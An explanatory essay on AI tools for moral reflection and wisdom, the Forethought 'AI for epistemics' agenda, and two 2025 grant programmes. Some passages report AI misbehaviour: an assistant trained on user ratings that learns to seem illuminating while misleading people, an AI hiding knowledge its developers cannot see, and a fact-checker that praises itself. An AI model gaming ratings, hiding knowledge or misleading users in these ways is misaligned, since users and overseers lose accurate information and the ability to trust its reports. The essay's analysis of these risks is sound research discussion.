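# AI tools for wisdom, reflection and philosophical deliberation: the proposals, the prototypes and the evidence

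## What these tools are meant to do

A reflection tool is an AI system meant to help a person think through a question of value, belief or decision, such as whether to leave a marriage or what one generation owes the next. Almost all of them run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from large amounts of text to write a plausible reply to nearly anything a user types. A few reflection tools are prototypes that philosophers and psychologists built for this purpose, but most use probably happens in ordinary chatbots, which people already consult about their jobs and families. Some researchers want better versions soon as part of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

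A tool can help someone think by informing them, which means gathering the facts and considerations that bear on the question, by questioning them to draw out and test their own reasons, or by concluding for them with a verdict. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of imagined products from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assigns informing and questioning to separate tools. Its "deep briefing" tool sets out who has a stake, what the options are and where the uncertainty lies, as a good chief of staff would. Its "reflection scaffolding" tool is a coach that lets the user do most of the talking and occasionally offers a question or an observation. Forethought wants both tools to leave the decision to the user.

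*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning more finely, into four steps: finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action. An informing tool does the first two steps, and a concluding tool does all four. A questioning tool leaves all four to the person and aims to help her do them better.

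### One decision, three kinds of help

In this invented case, Ruth is 56, and her 84-year-old father lives alone an hour's drive away. He has fallen twice this winter, and the second time he lay on the kitchen floor until morning. He wants to stay in his house. After her mother's funeral, Ruth promised him that she would never put him in a home. Her brother, who lives abroad, thinks their father should have moved into one already. On the evening after the second fall, Ruth types all this into a reflection tool and asks what she should do.

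An informing tool would reply with a brief setting out what daily visits, live-in care and a care home each involve and roughly cost where her father lives, whether a doctor might be able to treat the cause of the falls, and what legal weight his wishes carry while he can still decide for himself. It would add considerations Ruth left out, such as his loneliness in the house or the strain on her own health. Ruth would still have to weigh another year in his own home against the risk of him spending another night on the kitchen floor, and she could easily finish reading better informed but no closer to a decision. The order of the brief would also influence her, since opening with the danger of falls would affect her thinking differently from opening with her father's wishes.

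A questioning tool would ask Ruth what exactly she promised, what she thought her father was afraid of when he asked for the promise, and whether she would see it differently if her brother lived nearby. It might point out that she has written "guilty" four times about the care home and never about leaving him where he is, and ask what she makes of that. Researchers call such a tool a non-directive or Socratic assistant. Ruth has to answer the questions and make the decision herself, and she has to get the facts from somewhere else. If she is wrong about what live-in care costs, she may never find out from the conversation.

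A concluding tool would tell Ruth to arrange a six-week trial stay, tell her father about it before booking, and plan on a permanent move if he falls again. It would probably give reasons. Ruth would be left to accept or reject the advice, and to check the reasons if she has the energy. She would also have to explain the decision to her father, who is unlikely to accept "the program recommended it" as an explanation. This is the clearest kind of directive assistant, a tool that supplies arguments, evidence or advice for a particular conclusion. An informing tool also becomes directive if its selection of facts favors one conclusion.

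Current models seem to have the moral knowledge needed for the informing job, although their ordinary replies don't always include it. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought a good analysis should meet. Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the experts' task of listing the points that matter in 100 of these scenarios. The models' lists captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content of the experts' lists. When the same models wrote free-form answers, they scored only 68.2 to 71.9 against the same criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models have the moral knowledge but that open-ended questions fail to bring it out. This conclusion calls for some caution because another language model judged what counted as a match, and four much smaller and older models did nearly as well at listing (81.2 to 86.2 percent).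 That could mean that the knowledge is widespread or that the automated judge accepts loose matches.

### Considered judgment and endorsement

Ruth is asking on a bad evening, and what she feels sure of then may not be what she thinks on reflection. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought we should start from considered judgments, which a person holds after informed, unhurried thought, rather than from first reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives his three conditions for a considered judgment. The person must be able to judge well, which requires being reasonably well informed. She must have the opportunity to judge well, so she should not be frightened or upset. And she must want to get the answer right, which Rawls took to mean, among other things, that she does not stand to gain or lose from the answer.

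Ruth fails all of them tonight. A tool can help with the first by informing her, and perhaps with the second by suggesting that she sleep on it. The third is harder to help with for any tool meant for personal decisions, because the people who consult it nearly always have something at stake. Ruth's weekends and her inheritance depend on the answer, and the best a tool can do is get her to notice that she has a stake in it.

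Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgments they hold only hesitantly. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection begins, and his objection seems right for reflection tools. Ruth's faint sense that her father is braver about the risk than she is might matter more than anything she is certain of, and a good questioner would bring it up. Someone can meet every condition for a considered judgment and still be badly wrong.

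Endorsement is a different test, based on whether a person approves of a choice or belief when she later looks back on it with time to think. Forethought builds its designs around endorsement. Its "guardian angel", a program that steps in when a user is about to do something rash, puts what the user will approve of later ahead of what she wants in the moment. Forethought acknowledges that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. A second difficulty is that some choices change the person who makes them. A year after the move, Ruth may approve of it because it was right, or because a year of free weekends has changed what she cares about, and we cannot tell which from her approval alone.

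### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of how someone gets from considered judgments to a settled view began in logic. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, argued that people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by checking each against the other. When a rule and an inference conflict, one of them has to change. Rawls applied the procedure to ethics and named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit.

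Suppose Ruth starts from the principle that a promise to a parent binds, whatever happens. She also judges that it would be wrong to leave her father where he might spend another night on the floor. If no care at home can rule that out, the principle and the judgment conflict. She trusts the judgment more, so she revises the principle and now holds that a promise binds unless keeping it would harm the person it was meant to protect.

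Then she tries the new version on a different case. Her aunt is 70, climbs alone in winter, and once made Ruth promise not to interfere. The rewritten principle would let Ruth break that promise and stop her. That strikes Ruth as plainly wrong, because her aunt knows the risk and has accepted it. So Ruth revises the principle again to say that a promise binds unless keeping it would harm someone who has not knowingly accepted the danger. This version applies to her father as well. If he understands what another fall could do to him and still prefers his house, the principle counts against Ruth's original judgment that he cannot be left there, and she may give that judgment up.

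When beliefs clash, a person revises whichever seems less likely to be correct on due consideration, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*. Rawls and Goodman agree up to this point. But Rawls called the result a narrow equilibrium and wanted people to seek a wide one, which also takes in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could fully reach a wide equilibrium. The method understandably attracts people who build AI tools, since a language model can produce rival principles and awkward cases far faster than a person can. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the procedure into a formal model.

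Critics complain that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be a fiction. Defenders reply that a view that has survived wide reflection at least has more in its favor than one that hasn't, which seems a fair but limited reply. The objection most relevant to reflection tools is that two people can reach different equilibria, and so can one person on different days. Rawls accepted that the "course of reflection itself" might affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which professional philosophers' judgments shifted with the order and framing of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

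Ruth's conclusion depended heavily on the example of the aunt. If Ruth had thought instead of a drunk friend demanding the car keys she had promised to return, her second principle would have passed the test and her father would be moving out. A tool that picks the cases has some control over what the user concludes, even if it never argues for anything.

### Why there is no answer key

If a care home charges £1,200 a week, a year there costs £62,400. Anyone can check that figure, and a program that gave a different one would be wrong. But there is no independent standard for checking an answer about whether Ruth should move her father. Such a standard is usually called ground truth.

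Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so some appeal to human judgment is unavoidable. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, defines philosophy as looking for answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers". When Chiu and colleagues test AI models on moral dilemmas, they score the reasoning and not the verdict, because a dilemma can have several defensible conclusions, whereas problems in mathematics and programming often have objectively correct answers.

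Parts of Ruth's question do have factual answers, such as what care costs and whether a change of medicine would steady her father's walking. Some verdicts are indefensible, such as one that never considers what he wants. Many philosophers also think that moral questions have true answers, but there is no agreed way to look them up, which is a serious problem for a concluding tool. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, criticise proposals that treat AI as an oracle which reliably gives the right answer, because people could recognise such a machine only if they already knew much of what they are still working out.

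### What "wisdom" means here

Wisdom is a promised benefit in much of the writing on these tools, and psychologists have tried to define it. In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to sort out their field's competing definitions. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) calls the result the common wisdom model. It describes wisdom as the morally grounded use of metacognition in reasoning and problem-solving. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one does not know enough or has considered only one side.

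In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) build on this by asking what wisdom is for. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", they write, because every problem would come with a correct answer and a way to find it. They describe wisdom as a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, which calculation cannot settle. Ruth's problem is intractable for three reasons: safety and independence cannot be measured on the same scale, she cannot list all the ways the next two years might go, and the choice may change her preferences.

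People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories, but these conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. To decide which to follow, people use metacognitive strategies such as seeking missing information and checking that the outcome makes sense. Johnson and colleagues name intellectual humility, seeking other perspectives and balancing people's interests among the skills involved. Ruth, for example, might ask her father's doctor about the falls before trusting her own reading of them, and then ask her father.

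This working definition is usable, and its emphasis on how a person reasons suits questions with no known correct answer, but it is disputed. The Toronto group itself recorded small disagreements about the moral part. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, argue that the common model needs an account of how people understand other minds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers still disagree about whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it, and even about whether wisdom belongs to a person or to a person in a particular situation. Wisdom is also hard to measure, because questionnaires invite flattering answers and leave out the context that wise judgment is supposed to respond to. Cotton-Barratt uses a much thinner definition, thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, which has no moral component. A careful scheme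 for getting hold of the father's house might count as wise under that definition, but not under the Toronto group's.

### Strengthening and substitution

Two further terms describe a tool's effect on its user. A tool strengthens someone's judgment if it leaves her better able to judge, including when she doesn't have the tool. Suppose that three years later Ruth's mother-in-law begins to fail. The tool has strengthened Ruth's judgment if she now asks early on, without its help, what her mother-in-law is afraid of, and notices when she is deciding out of guilt. Substitution means that the person adopts the tool's answer instead of judging for herself. This would be the case if Ruth took the six-week plan because the program suggested it, then went back to the program for her next decision.

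Philosophers made a similar distinction before the current chatbots existed. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) argues that AI could be more effective than human teaching at improving people morally only if it aimed to make them better at deciding reflectively for themselves, rather than to influence their behaviour directly. Volkman and Gabriels distinguish "auxiliary" proposals, in which AI augments human moral judgment, from "exhaustive" ones, in which AI replaces it.

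The two terms do not correspond exactly to informing, questioning and concluding. A user can learn from a verdict that comes with clear reasons, and she can come to rely so heavily on a patient questioner that she stops questioning herself. A tool can also do neither, if it helps Ruth make one good decision but leaves her abilities unchanged. Substitution is not necessarily foolish. Johnson and colleagues count deference to someone who knows more among the marks of wisdom, and give the example of a leading cardiologist who adopts a junior colleague's view because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They list it as an open question whether wide use of wise AI would cause human wisdom to decline, as people handed over the monitoring of their own thinking, or would extend it as a "cognitive prosthetic".

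## The argument for building epistemic tools early

Ruth's decision affects one family, but the researchers who most want better tools soon are mainly concerned with bigger decisions, such as how to control very capable AI or whether AI systems should have rights. They fear that people will make those decisions badly and in a hurry. They call their field AI for epistemics ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief). It covers efforts to make AI answers more truthful and to build tools that help users find out what is true. Reflection tools, forecasting systems and fact-checkers all belong to it.

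The agenda took shape in Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of projects for a world in which AI transforms society within about ten years. Finnveden gave a fuller argument that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt widened the agenda to other protective uses of AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden considered what changes once AI does much of the work of building the tools.

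### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with Finnveden's forecast that AI will eventually automate most of the work of finding things out and telling people about them. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and if developers learn to train AI that reliably seeks the truth, a minister could question it with less fear of being misled than she has with her human advisers. Finnveden also warns that people have less reason to keep their own beliefs accurate once AI makes the decisions that matter for their power. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to have a large influence on belief, but they treat that influence as a danger to humanity's collective ability to reason well.

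The next step in the argument is that most catastrophes would be unforced errors, meaning avoidable mistakes. Almost nobody with power wants humanity to die out or lose control to AI, so if either happens, the most likely reason is that people misjudged the danger. Finnveden says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's present position to that of a crew who land on an unknown planet and simply open the airlock, which they would survive only by luck.

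Finnveden's estimate is a personal judgment, and it assumes that people who see a danger can act on it together. Two companies can both know that their race is dangerous and keep racing, because whichever stops first falls behind. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt address this by calling for separate coordination tools, such as automated negotiators that could help rival laboratories or countries find a deal. That seems right, and if so, better beliefs alone would prevent fewer disasters than the talk of unforced errors suggests.

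Some unforced errors would be moral. Finnveden thinks good tools could help people imagine what a moral principle would lead to, predict which ways of deliberating go wrong, and see which factual beliefs lie behind a moral disagreement. Ruth and her brother, for instance, may disagree about the care home only because they expect different consequences from another fall.

The third step is that early tools shape later ones, though Finnveden is less sure of this one. He argues that people with poor methods cannot tell which methods are better, so bad thinking tends to persist, and that good thinking makes further improvement easier. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *AI for epistemics*, offer the Scientific Revolution as an example of good thinking reinforcing itself, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as an example of bad thinking doing the same. Both examples are extreme,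 and Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt accept that self-correcting forces also exist. Finnveden's other reason, which doesn't depend on this feedback, is that people will more readily back a powerful new method before they learn that it contradicts them. A government might pay for an impartial forecasting service this year, then try to close it next year after it predicts that the government's housing policy will fail.

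The last step in the argument is that deliberate effort can change the order in which capabilities arrive, which is the idea behind differential development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that the market will build most valuable applications before long, and that nobody could bring one forward by decades. Commercially obvious applications may arrive a few weeks sooner, but others could arrive many months or even years sooner, and a few months can matter a great deal when AI is improving fast. For example, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA is far more useful if laboratories install it before, rather than after, an AI model can help an amateur design a virus.

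Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up useful AI applications. Developers can collect training data, write good tests for the task, and build scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks up the work and feeds it the right information. They can also persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to devote some of it to the application, or simply fix a bad interface. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer this approach to slowing dangerous technology down, because anyone can build something useful without permission, while a slowdown usually needs broad agreement. They recommend that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) focus on such applications now, and think the right share could later exceed half.

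One objection is that building these tools early will have no lasting effect. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers two ways this could happen. Investment by people with good intentions may only displace what companies would have spent, and a new generation of models can make old work obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought answers that a short-lived gain still matters if it comes at a crucial time, and that builders can choose applications the market neglects. This is reasonable, but it requires builders to know roughly when the crucial time will be.

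### What to speed up, and relative to what

Advice to speed up good capabilities is useless unless it specifies which ones are good. Finnveden contrasts three pairs of related abilities, and in each pair he wants one to develop faster than the other.

Persuading people of true things is a different ability from persuading them of anything. If an AI can argue for a falsehood as convincingly as for a truth, being convinced by it is no evidence that its claim is true. Finnveden cites a test from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

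Finnveden also distinguishes understanding the world from building new technology. He counts forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, AI research, biotechnology and robotics as building. He suspects, but is not confident, that understanding should advance faster, because new technologies cause accidents and give weapons to the wrong people. He gives four reasons for thinking that the two can advance at different rates. Builders usually get quicker and clearer feedback, and they can more often rely on precise mathematical models. Their work also divides into specialised pieces, while a question about a trade war draws on messy evidence from many fields. Finally, political bias distorts judgments about trade wars more than judgments about batteries. He notes that all four have exceptions.

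The remaining contrast is between what developers can use an AI's abilities for and what the AI can use them for itself. In Finnveden's example, an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful ways of investigating the world, yet its developers would see only a list of predicted prices. If the AI had aims of its own, that hidden knowledge would be dangerous. Even if it had none, developers could direct its full ability only at goals that are easy to measure, and whether a user was persuaded is easier to measure than whether the claims that persuaded her were true.

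Finnveden thinks research on scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge helps with all three. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise an AI more capable than they are, often with help from AI. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the report directly. With such methods, a reader could ignore an AI's unsupported assertions and still accept a conclusion backed by an argument in small steps, any of which she could check.

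### Choosing work that will last

Finnveden would also apply two filters to each project. The first rules out improvements that would come anyway with more computing power. The "bitter lesson" of AI research is that methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human expertise. A forecasting program with a hand-written routine for looking up how often similar events have happened would probably fail this filter, since Finnveden expects later systems to consider such rates flexibly without being told when to.

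The second filter rules out work that industry will pay for anyway. Companies already have strong reasons to teach AI to carry out long tasks or navigate websites. Those abilities would make an epistemic tool much better, but a charity would add little by funding them.

Two of Finnveden's favourite projects pass both. In one, some AI systems write forecasting questions, others answer them, and others look up what happened and score the answers. The supply of practice questions then grows with computing power and needs no experts. In the other, researchers run experiments on which kinds of argument, and which ways of talking with an AI, lead people towards the truth in areas where checking is hard. This second project is somewhat urgent because people can't be tested on forecasting events they have already read about in the news. Developers may one day avoid this problem with models by training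 them only on text written up to a chosen date and testing their forecasts of later events.

A project that fails a filter may still be useful. Its staff learn skills they can use on later models, and an impressive demonstration might persuade an AI company or a government to invest. Finnveden is only moderately hopeful about demonstrations, because he doesn't know what changes people's expectations in those organizations.

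### How the bottleneck moves

By 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden thought the main limit on epistemic tools had changed. Two years earlier it had been the quality of the underlying models. Now many useful tools could run on existing models, but nobody had put in the effort to develop them. They expected the limit to change again as AI took over more of research and programming. If a company could turn a large computing budget directly into design, engineering and experiments, a shortage of developers would stop mattering.

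Computing power would then become scarce, which favours whoever has the most money. The other constraints are harder to overcome with money. People have to trust a tool enough to adopt it before it can help them, and they tend to trust what others already use. Developers also need ground truth to know whether they are improving anything. Coding assistants became so good partly because their developers have plenty of it, but nothing comparable shows whether a philosopher's new distinction clarifies a problem or merely satisfies the reader. Developers can ask people to judge, but human judgment makes up a growing share of the cost as everything else gets cheaper.

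The constraint differs from tool to tool. Forecasting has few problems with ground truth, and a public record of its accuracy can build trust. Misinformation trackers are more worrying. Building a good one now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but if computing power becomes enough, an irresponsible organisation can build one nearly as easily. Conceptual research, including philosophy, has the worst ground truth problem of the three.

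Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore recommend focusing now on work that future AI labour won't speed up much, such as collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions to use later as training data.

### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

Epistemic misalignment, one of the two main risks Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden name in their own programme, means that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. It can happen without malice. Suppose a company trains a philosophical assistant on ratings from users, who give higher marks to answers they find illuminating. Over many rounds the assistant gets better at seeming illuminating. People are poor at telling on the spot whether an answer is illuminating or only seems so, so the ratings don't reveal the problem. In Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's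 own example, such tools mislead humanity about digital minds, and we might then hand the future over to AI systems that feel nothing, or mistreat AI systems that do feel.

Using a second AI to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the checker may share the error. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they have no clear picture of a solution. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a commenter argued that only a solution to metaphilosophy would give high justified confidence. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and solving it would tell us what a philosophical assistant should aim for. One of the authors replied that he wanted to do things that help somewhat, and accepted that a good outcome would also take luck. The commenter thought the paper should have said so, since the head of an AI company might read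 it and conclude that the problem was under control.

The author had a good answer on metaphilosophy, which is that people might not care about doing good philosophy even if someone worked out what it was. But the commenter was right about the warning. The author drew a comparison with climate policy, but readers of an article on that subject already know that one measure won't solve the problem, while hardly anyone knows how big this problem is.

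Trust lock-in happens when people come to rely on tools that don't deserve their trust and then can't easily leave them. For example, a mediocre fact-checking assistant might reach the market first. Millions of people would ask it what to believe, including which other assistants are reliable, and its owner would have a commercial reason to make it praise itself and disparage competitors. If a better assistant arrived two years later, hardly anyone would hear anything good about it. A political group could create the same lock-in deliberately with a tool that only looked neutral.

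The argument's third step depends on early tools shaping later ones. If they do, a bad early tool does lasting damage. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden still want early adoption. They argue that some tool will always come first, and that it would be worse if everyone who worried about lock-in left the work to others. This only helps if careful builders can tell that their own tool is good, which they cannot yet do for moral and philosophical questions. The pair's other proposal, to let outsiders inspect how such tools work and measure how they behave, is safer. They suggest that organisations with good motives and little money concentrate on publishing such evaluations.

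### Can understanding advance without building?

The most serious objection to the programme is that the contrast between understanding and building doesn't hold for AI development. Much of research consists of working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows. An AI that helps a diplomat do this better will also help engineers design its successor.

Steve Byrnes pressed this objection in the discussion of Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Demski uses "slop" to mean AI output that sounds convincing but is wrong, and he wants safety researchers to work on reducing it. Byrnes argued that the ability to form coherent, correct understandings of complicated subjects is what AI still lacks before it becomes truly dangerous. If so, solving slop a day sooner also brings the danger a day closer. He added that safety researchers who only wanted better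 AI help could get it by waiting six months, but they would be no safer. Another participant had imagined a better ratio, with three days gained on useful abilities for each day gained on dangerous ones, but neither of them had measurements to support their view.

Demski agreed that his proposal would probably speed up AI in general. But he thinks sloppy AI is also dangerous, because it does very well on everything people can test quickly, then fails abruptly on tasks just beyond that, where people have already begun to trust it. He compared humanity to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff, and imagined giving him magic shoes that make him faster but also improve his eyesight, reactions and wisdom. Demski would give him the shoes if the goal is for him to reach adulthood, but not if it is to prolong his teenage years. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that the shoes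 add more caution than speed, and Byrnes's point was that they might not.

Byrnes allowed for exceptions, such as JargonBot, a tool on the forum LessWrong that he said helps safety researchers slightly and has almost no chance of making AI more dangerous. Forethought makes a similar distinction in its appendices. An automated negotiator is peripheral to AI progress, so it could affect the pace only by attracting investment to AI or drawing talented people away from other AI work, and both effects are probably tiny. Automating research in one field could spill over into others, and in that case Forethought says to weigh the harm of any acceleration against the benefit.

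This is a good reply for products built on existing models, which include most reflection tools. A briefing program for Ruth does not help anyone design the next model. The reply is much weaker for the training methods that Finnveden favours. To avoid the bitter lesson, he selects work that improves with more computation, and a method that teaches a model to reason better about anything hard to check is likely to work on AI research too. The projects most likely to last may therefore also be the most likely to help AI research.

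Some evidence suggests that AI's abilities to understand and to build can advance at different rates, but so far building has advanced faster, the opposite of what the case for early epistemic tools calls for. A commenter on Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt's essay said in 2026 that AI was improving rapidly at mathematics and coding but barely at philosophy, long-range strategy or economics. He said he could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its opinion on whether the conclusions were reasonable. He blamed training that rewards models for answers a computer can check, since such checks exist for code but hardly at all for philosophy. Dwarkesh Patel's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* extends the point to scientific theories, which can take decades to judge, partly because the better theory may at first make worse predictions.

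Such training might even do harm. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inspecting Intelligence, suggests that the training narrows the range of ideas a model produces and teaches it to guess when it should admit ignorance. An older result is consistent with the claim about guessing. OpenAI's o3 model made up answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, against 16 percent for its predecessor o1. But the evidence on narrowing comes mostly from mathematics and code, and other groups dispute it. The essay's author knows of no test that compares a model's philosophical ability before and after this training. The training also makes models better at keeping a long argument coherent, which philosophy requires too.

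To reverse the trend, someone has to carry good reasoning over from questions with answers to questions without them. Finnveden describes how this might work in forecasting. AI systems can practise on tomorrow's news, where results come daily. Questions that take up to a year to resolve give fewer results, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning, such as arguments from analogy, tend to succeed. People would then use those lessons to judge forecasts beyond a year, since they can't wait for the results. As a safeguard, a separate team would try to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible on the shorter-range questions, to see whether its users noticed.

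This is a sensible plan for forecasting, where later events show which answers were right, but philosophy has no such check. A post in Forethought's newsletter concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between subjects where answers can be verified and subjects where they cannot. The historical evidence on whether technological progress depends on philosophy is mixed. The commenter on metaphilosophy noted that England invented analytic philosophy and began the Industrial Revolution, but that China today is a technological leader without, in his view, comparable progress in philosophy. If technological progress no longer depends on philosophy, good philosophical AI won't arrive as a by-product. Somebody would have to build it deliberately, which would make the programme more necessary but no easier.

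### Better information for people with bad aims

The argument that epistemic tools would help prevent unforced errors is strongest for disasters that nobody wants, such as extinction. It is weaker for coups, because the people who carry them out want them to happen. A parliament could use a forecasting tool to detect a plot, but the plotters could use the same tool to predict which generals will hesitate and which week the opposition will be abroad.

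Forethought's writers acknowledge this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry that whoever has the best epistemic tools will use them to make money or win elections, and so stay ahead. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt describe an elite that sees clearly and keeps everyone else confused on purpose.

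Finnveden's main remedy is to distribute powerful tools widely, so that governments, opposition parties and AI companies get them at about the same time and can check each other. This probably helps against plots that depend on secrecy or on fooling the public, since many people have a reason to expose them and only a few gain from their success. It helps less where one person can do the damage alone, or where the stronger side no longer needs to deceive anyone. Wide distribution also conflicts with the forecast that computing power will be the next bottleneck, because the best tools would then go first to those who can afford them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden hope that wealthy, public-spirited funders will step in, but admit that organisations with both the money and the right incentives may be hard to find.

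## Two programmes that fund the tools

In the summer of 2025, two organisations were paying people to build reflection tools and other aids to reasoning, for different reasons. The Future of Life Foundation fears that confused leaders will blunder into a catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute fears that people will get used to letting machines decide for them. The free-speech group FIRE, its partner in some of the grants, fears that AI will censor speech.

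### A fellowship aimed at catastrophe

The Future of Life Foundation exists to start new organisations. Its affiliate, the Future of Life Institute, does research, advocacy and grant-making. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives both organisations the mission of steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the launch post for the foundation's 2025 programme, describes a scenario in which leaders become disoriented as events speed up, misread the situation or fail to act together. The foundation made the large claim that the twelve-week fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

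The Future of Life Foundation's job advertisement, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere in the world. Fellows received $25,000 to $50,000 for 14 July to 3 October 2025, along with expert advice and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each was to build a pilot project and present it to possible funders, including the foundation, in the hope that some pilots would grow into organisations.

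The subject was tools for coordination and epistemics, so a fellow could spend the summer on negotiation software without considering questions of value. Vaughn Tan, who has taught in universities since 2008 and advises governments and companies on strategy, worked on those questions directly. In *Confidence Interval*, Tan (2025) presents a program meant to help a college student turn a thin argument about what is worth doing into a solid one in 15 minutes. Tan thinks poor reasoning about such questions is the most common cause of coordination problems. His example is Boeing's 737 MAX, where in his account different parts of the company unintentionally pursued conflicting ideas of "good performance", such as high output or low costs.

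Tan calls deciding what matters "meaningmaking" and reserves it for the user. The software takes the user through the steps of an argument, with AI as a "Socratic mirror only". For example, a student who writes that her city should build a tram line would have to work out what the line is for, perhaps shorter commutes or cleaner air, and why that matters more than whatever else the money could buy. The AI could reflect her reasons back to her, but it would not rank the aims.

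The first version was a paper worksheet without AI, built on the same division of labour. Tan explained in *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking* that first-year undergraduates who filled it in went from vague proposals to sharp arguments in two hours. This is encouraging for the method, but most of the benefit may come from a good worksheet rather than the software.

By the time of Tan's presentation, 44 people from educational institutions had tried the AI version. Over 95 percent wanted their institution to provide it, and one tester found 15 minutes with it "more helpful than an entire year-long module on critical thinking". Testers also reported that it improved arguments and saved instructors about an hour per student and students 45 minutes. These are all testers' opinions, and a better argument written with the tool doesn't show that the student argues better without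 it. Because the tool is meant to make people think, saving students 45 minutes is a questionable benefit unless they used to spend that time stuck.

### Grants for open inquiry and autonomy

The Cosmos Institute calls itself an academy for "philosopher-builders", technologists who try to build philosophical ideas into software. Its *Cosmos Grants* argues that writing took over some of our memory and the printing press took over copying, but that AI is the first technology to tempt us to hand over decisions about how to live. "First" is doubtful because horoscopes did that long ago, though AI, unlike a horoscope, can answer follow-up questions about a person's life.

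FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, approaches AI through its concern with free speech. *The Reality Test Project*, an essay by a civil-liberties lawyer at FIRE in the newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, treats free speech as above all a method for discovering which beliefs are false, because claims have to survive criticism. If so, an AI that everyone consulted and nobody argued with would be a loss even if it were usually right. When FIRE (2025) announced the joint programme that May, it warned of a "shadow censor" that buries dissent under hidden ranking rules and dulls judgment with flattery. It wanted AI that finds counter-arguments and prompts people to check their evidence.

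The joint programme had $1 million, part of it in computing credits. Awards were typically $1,000 to $10,000. Applicants got a decision in about three weeks, and winners had 90 days to produce a working prototype. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects chosen from hundreds of applications for their clarity of purpose, technical feasibility and commitment to truth-seeking. The institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* adds 24 people working on 20 projects, some of them on a general track outside the partnership with FIRE, and gives a total of more than 100 since launch.

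Even the smallest Future of Life Foundation stipend was two and a half times the top of the usual Cosmos range. A $25,000 stipend can support someone for a summer, which a $5,000 grant usually can't. The first Cosmos winners included a Harvard professor, a GitHub engineer and an NBC reporter, who presumably built their prototypes alongside their jobs. Small, fast grants let Cosmos back strange ideas that a larger funder would turn down, but they also make it likely that many prototypes won't be developed further after the 90 days end.

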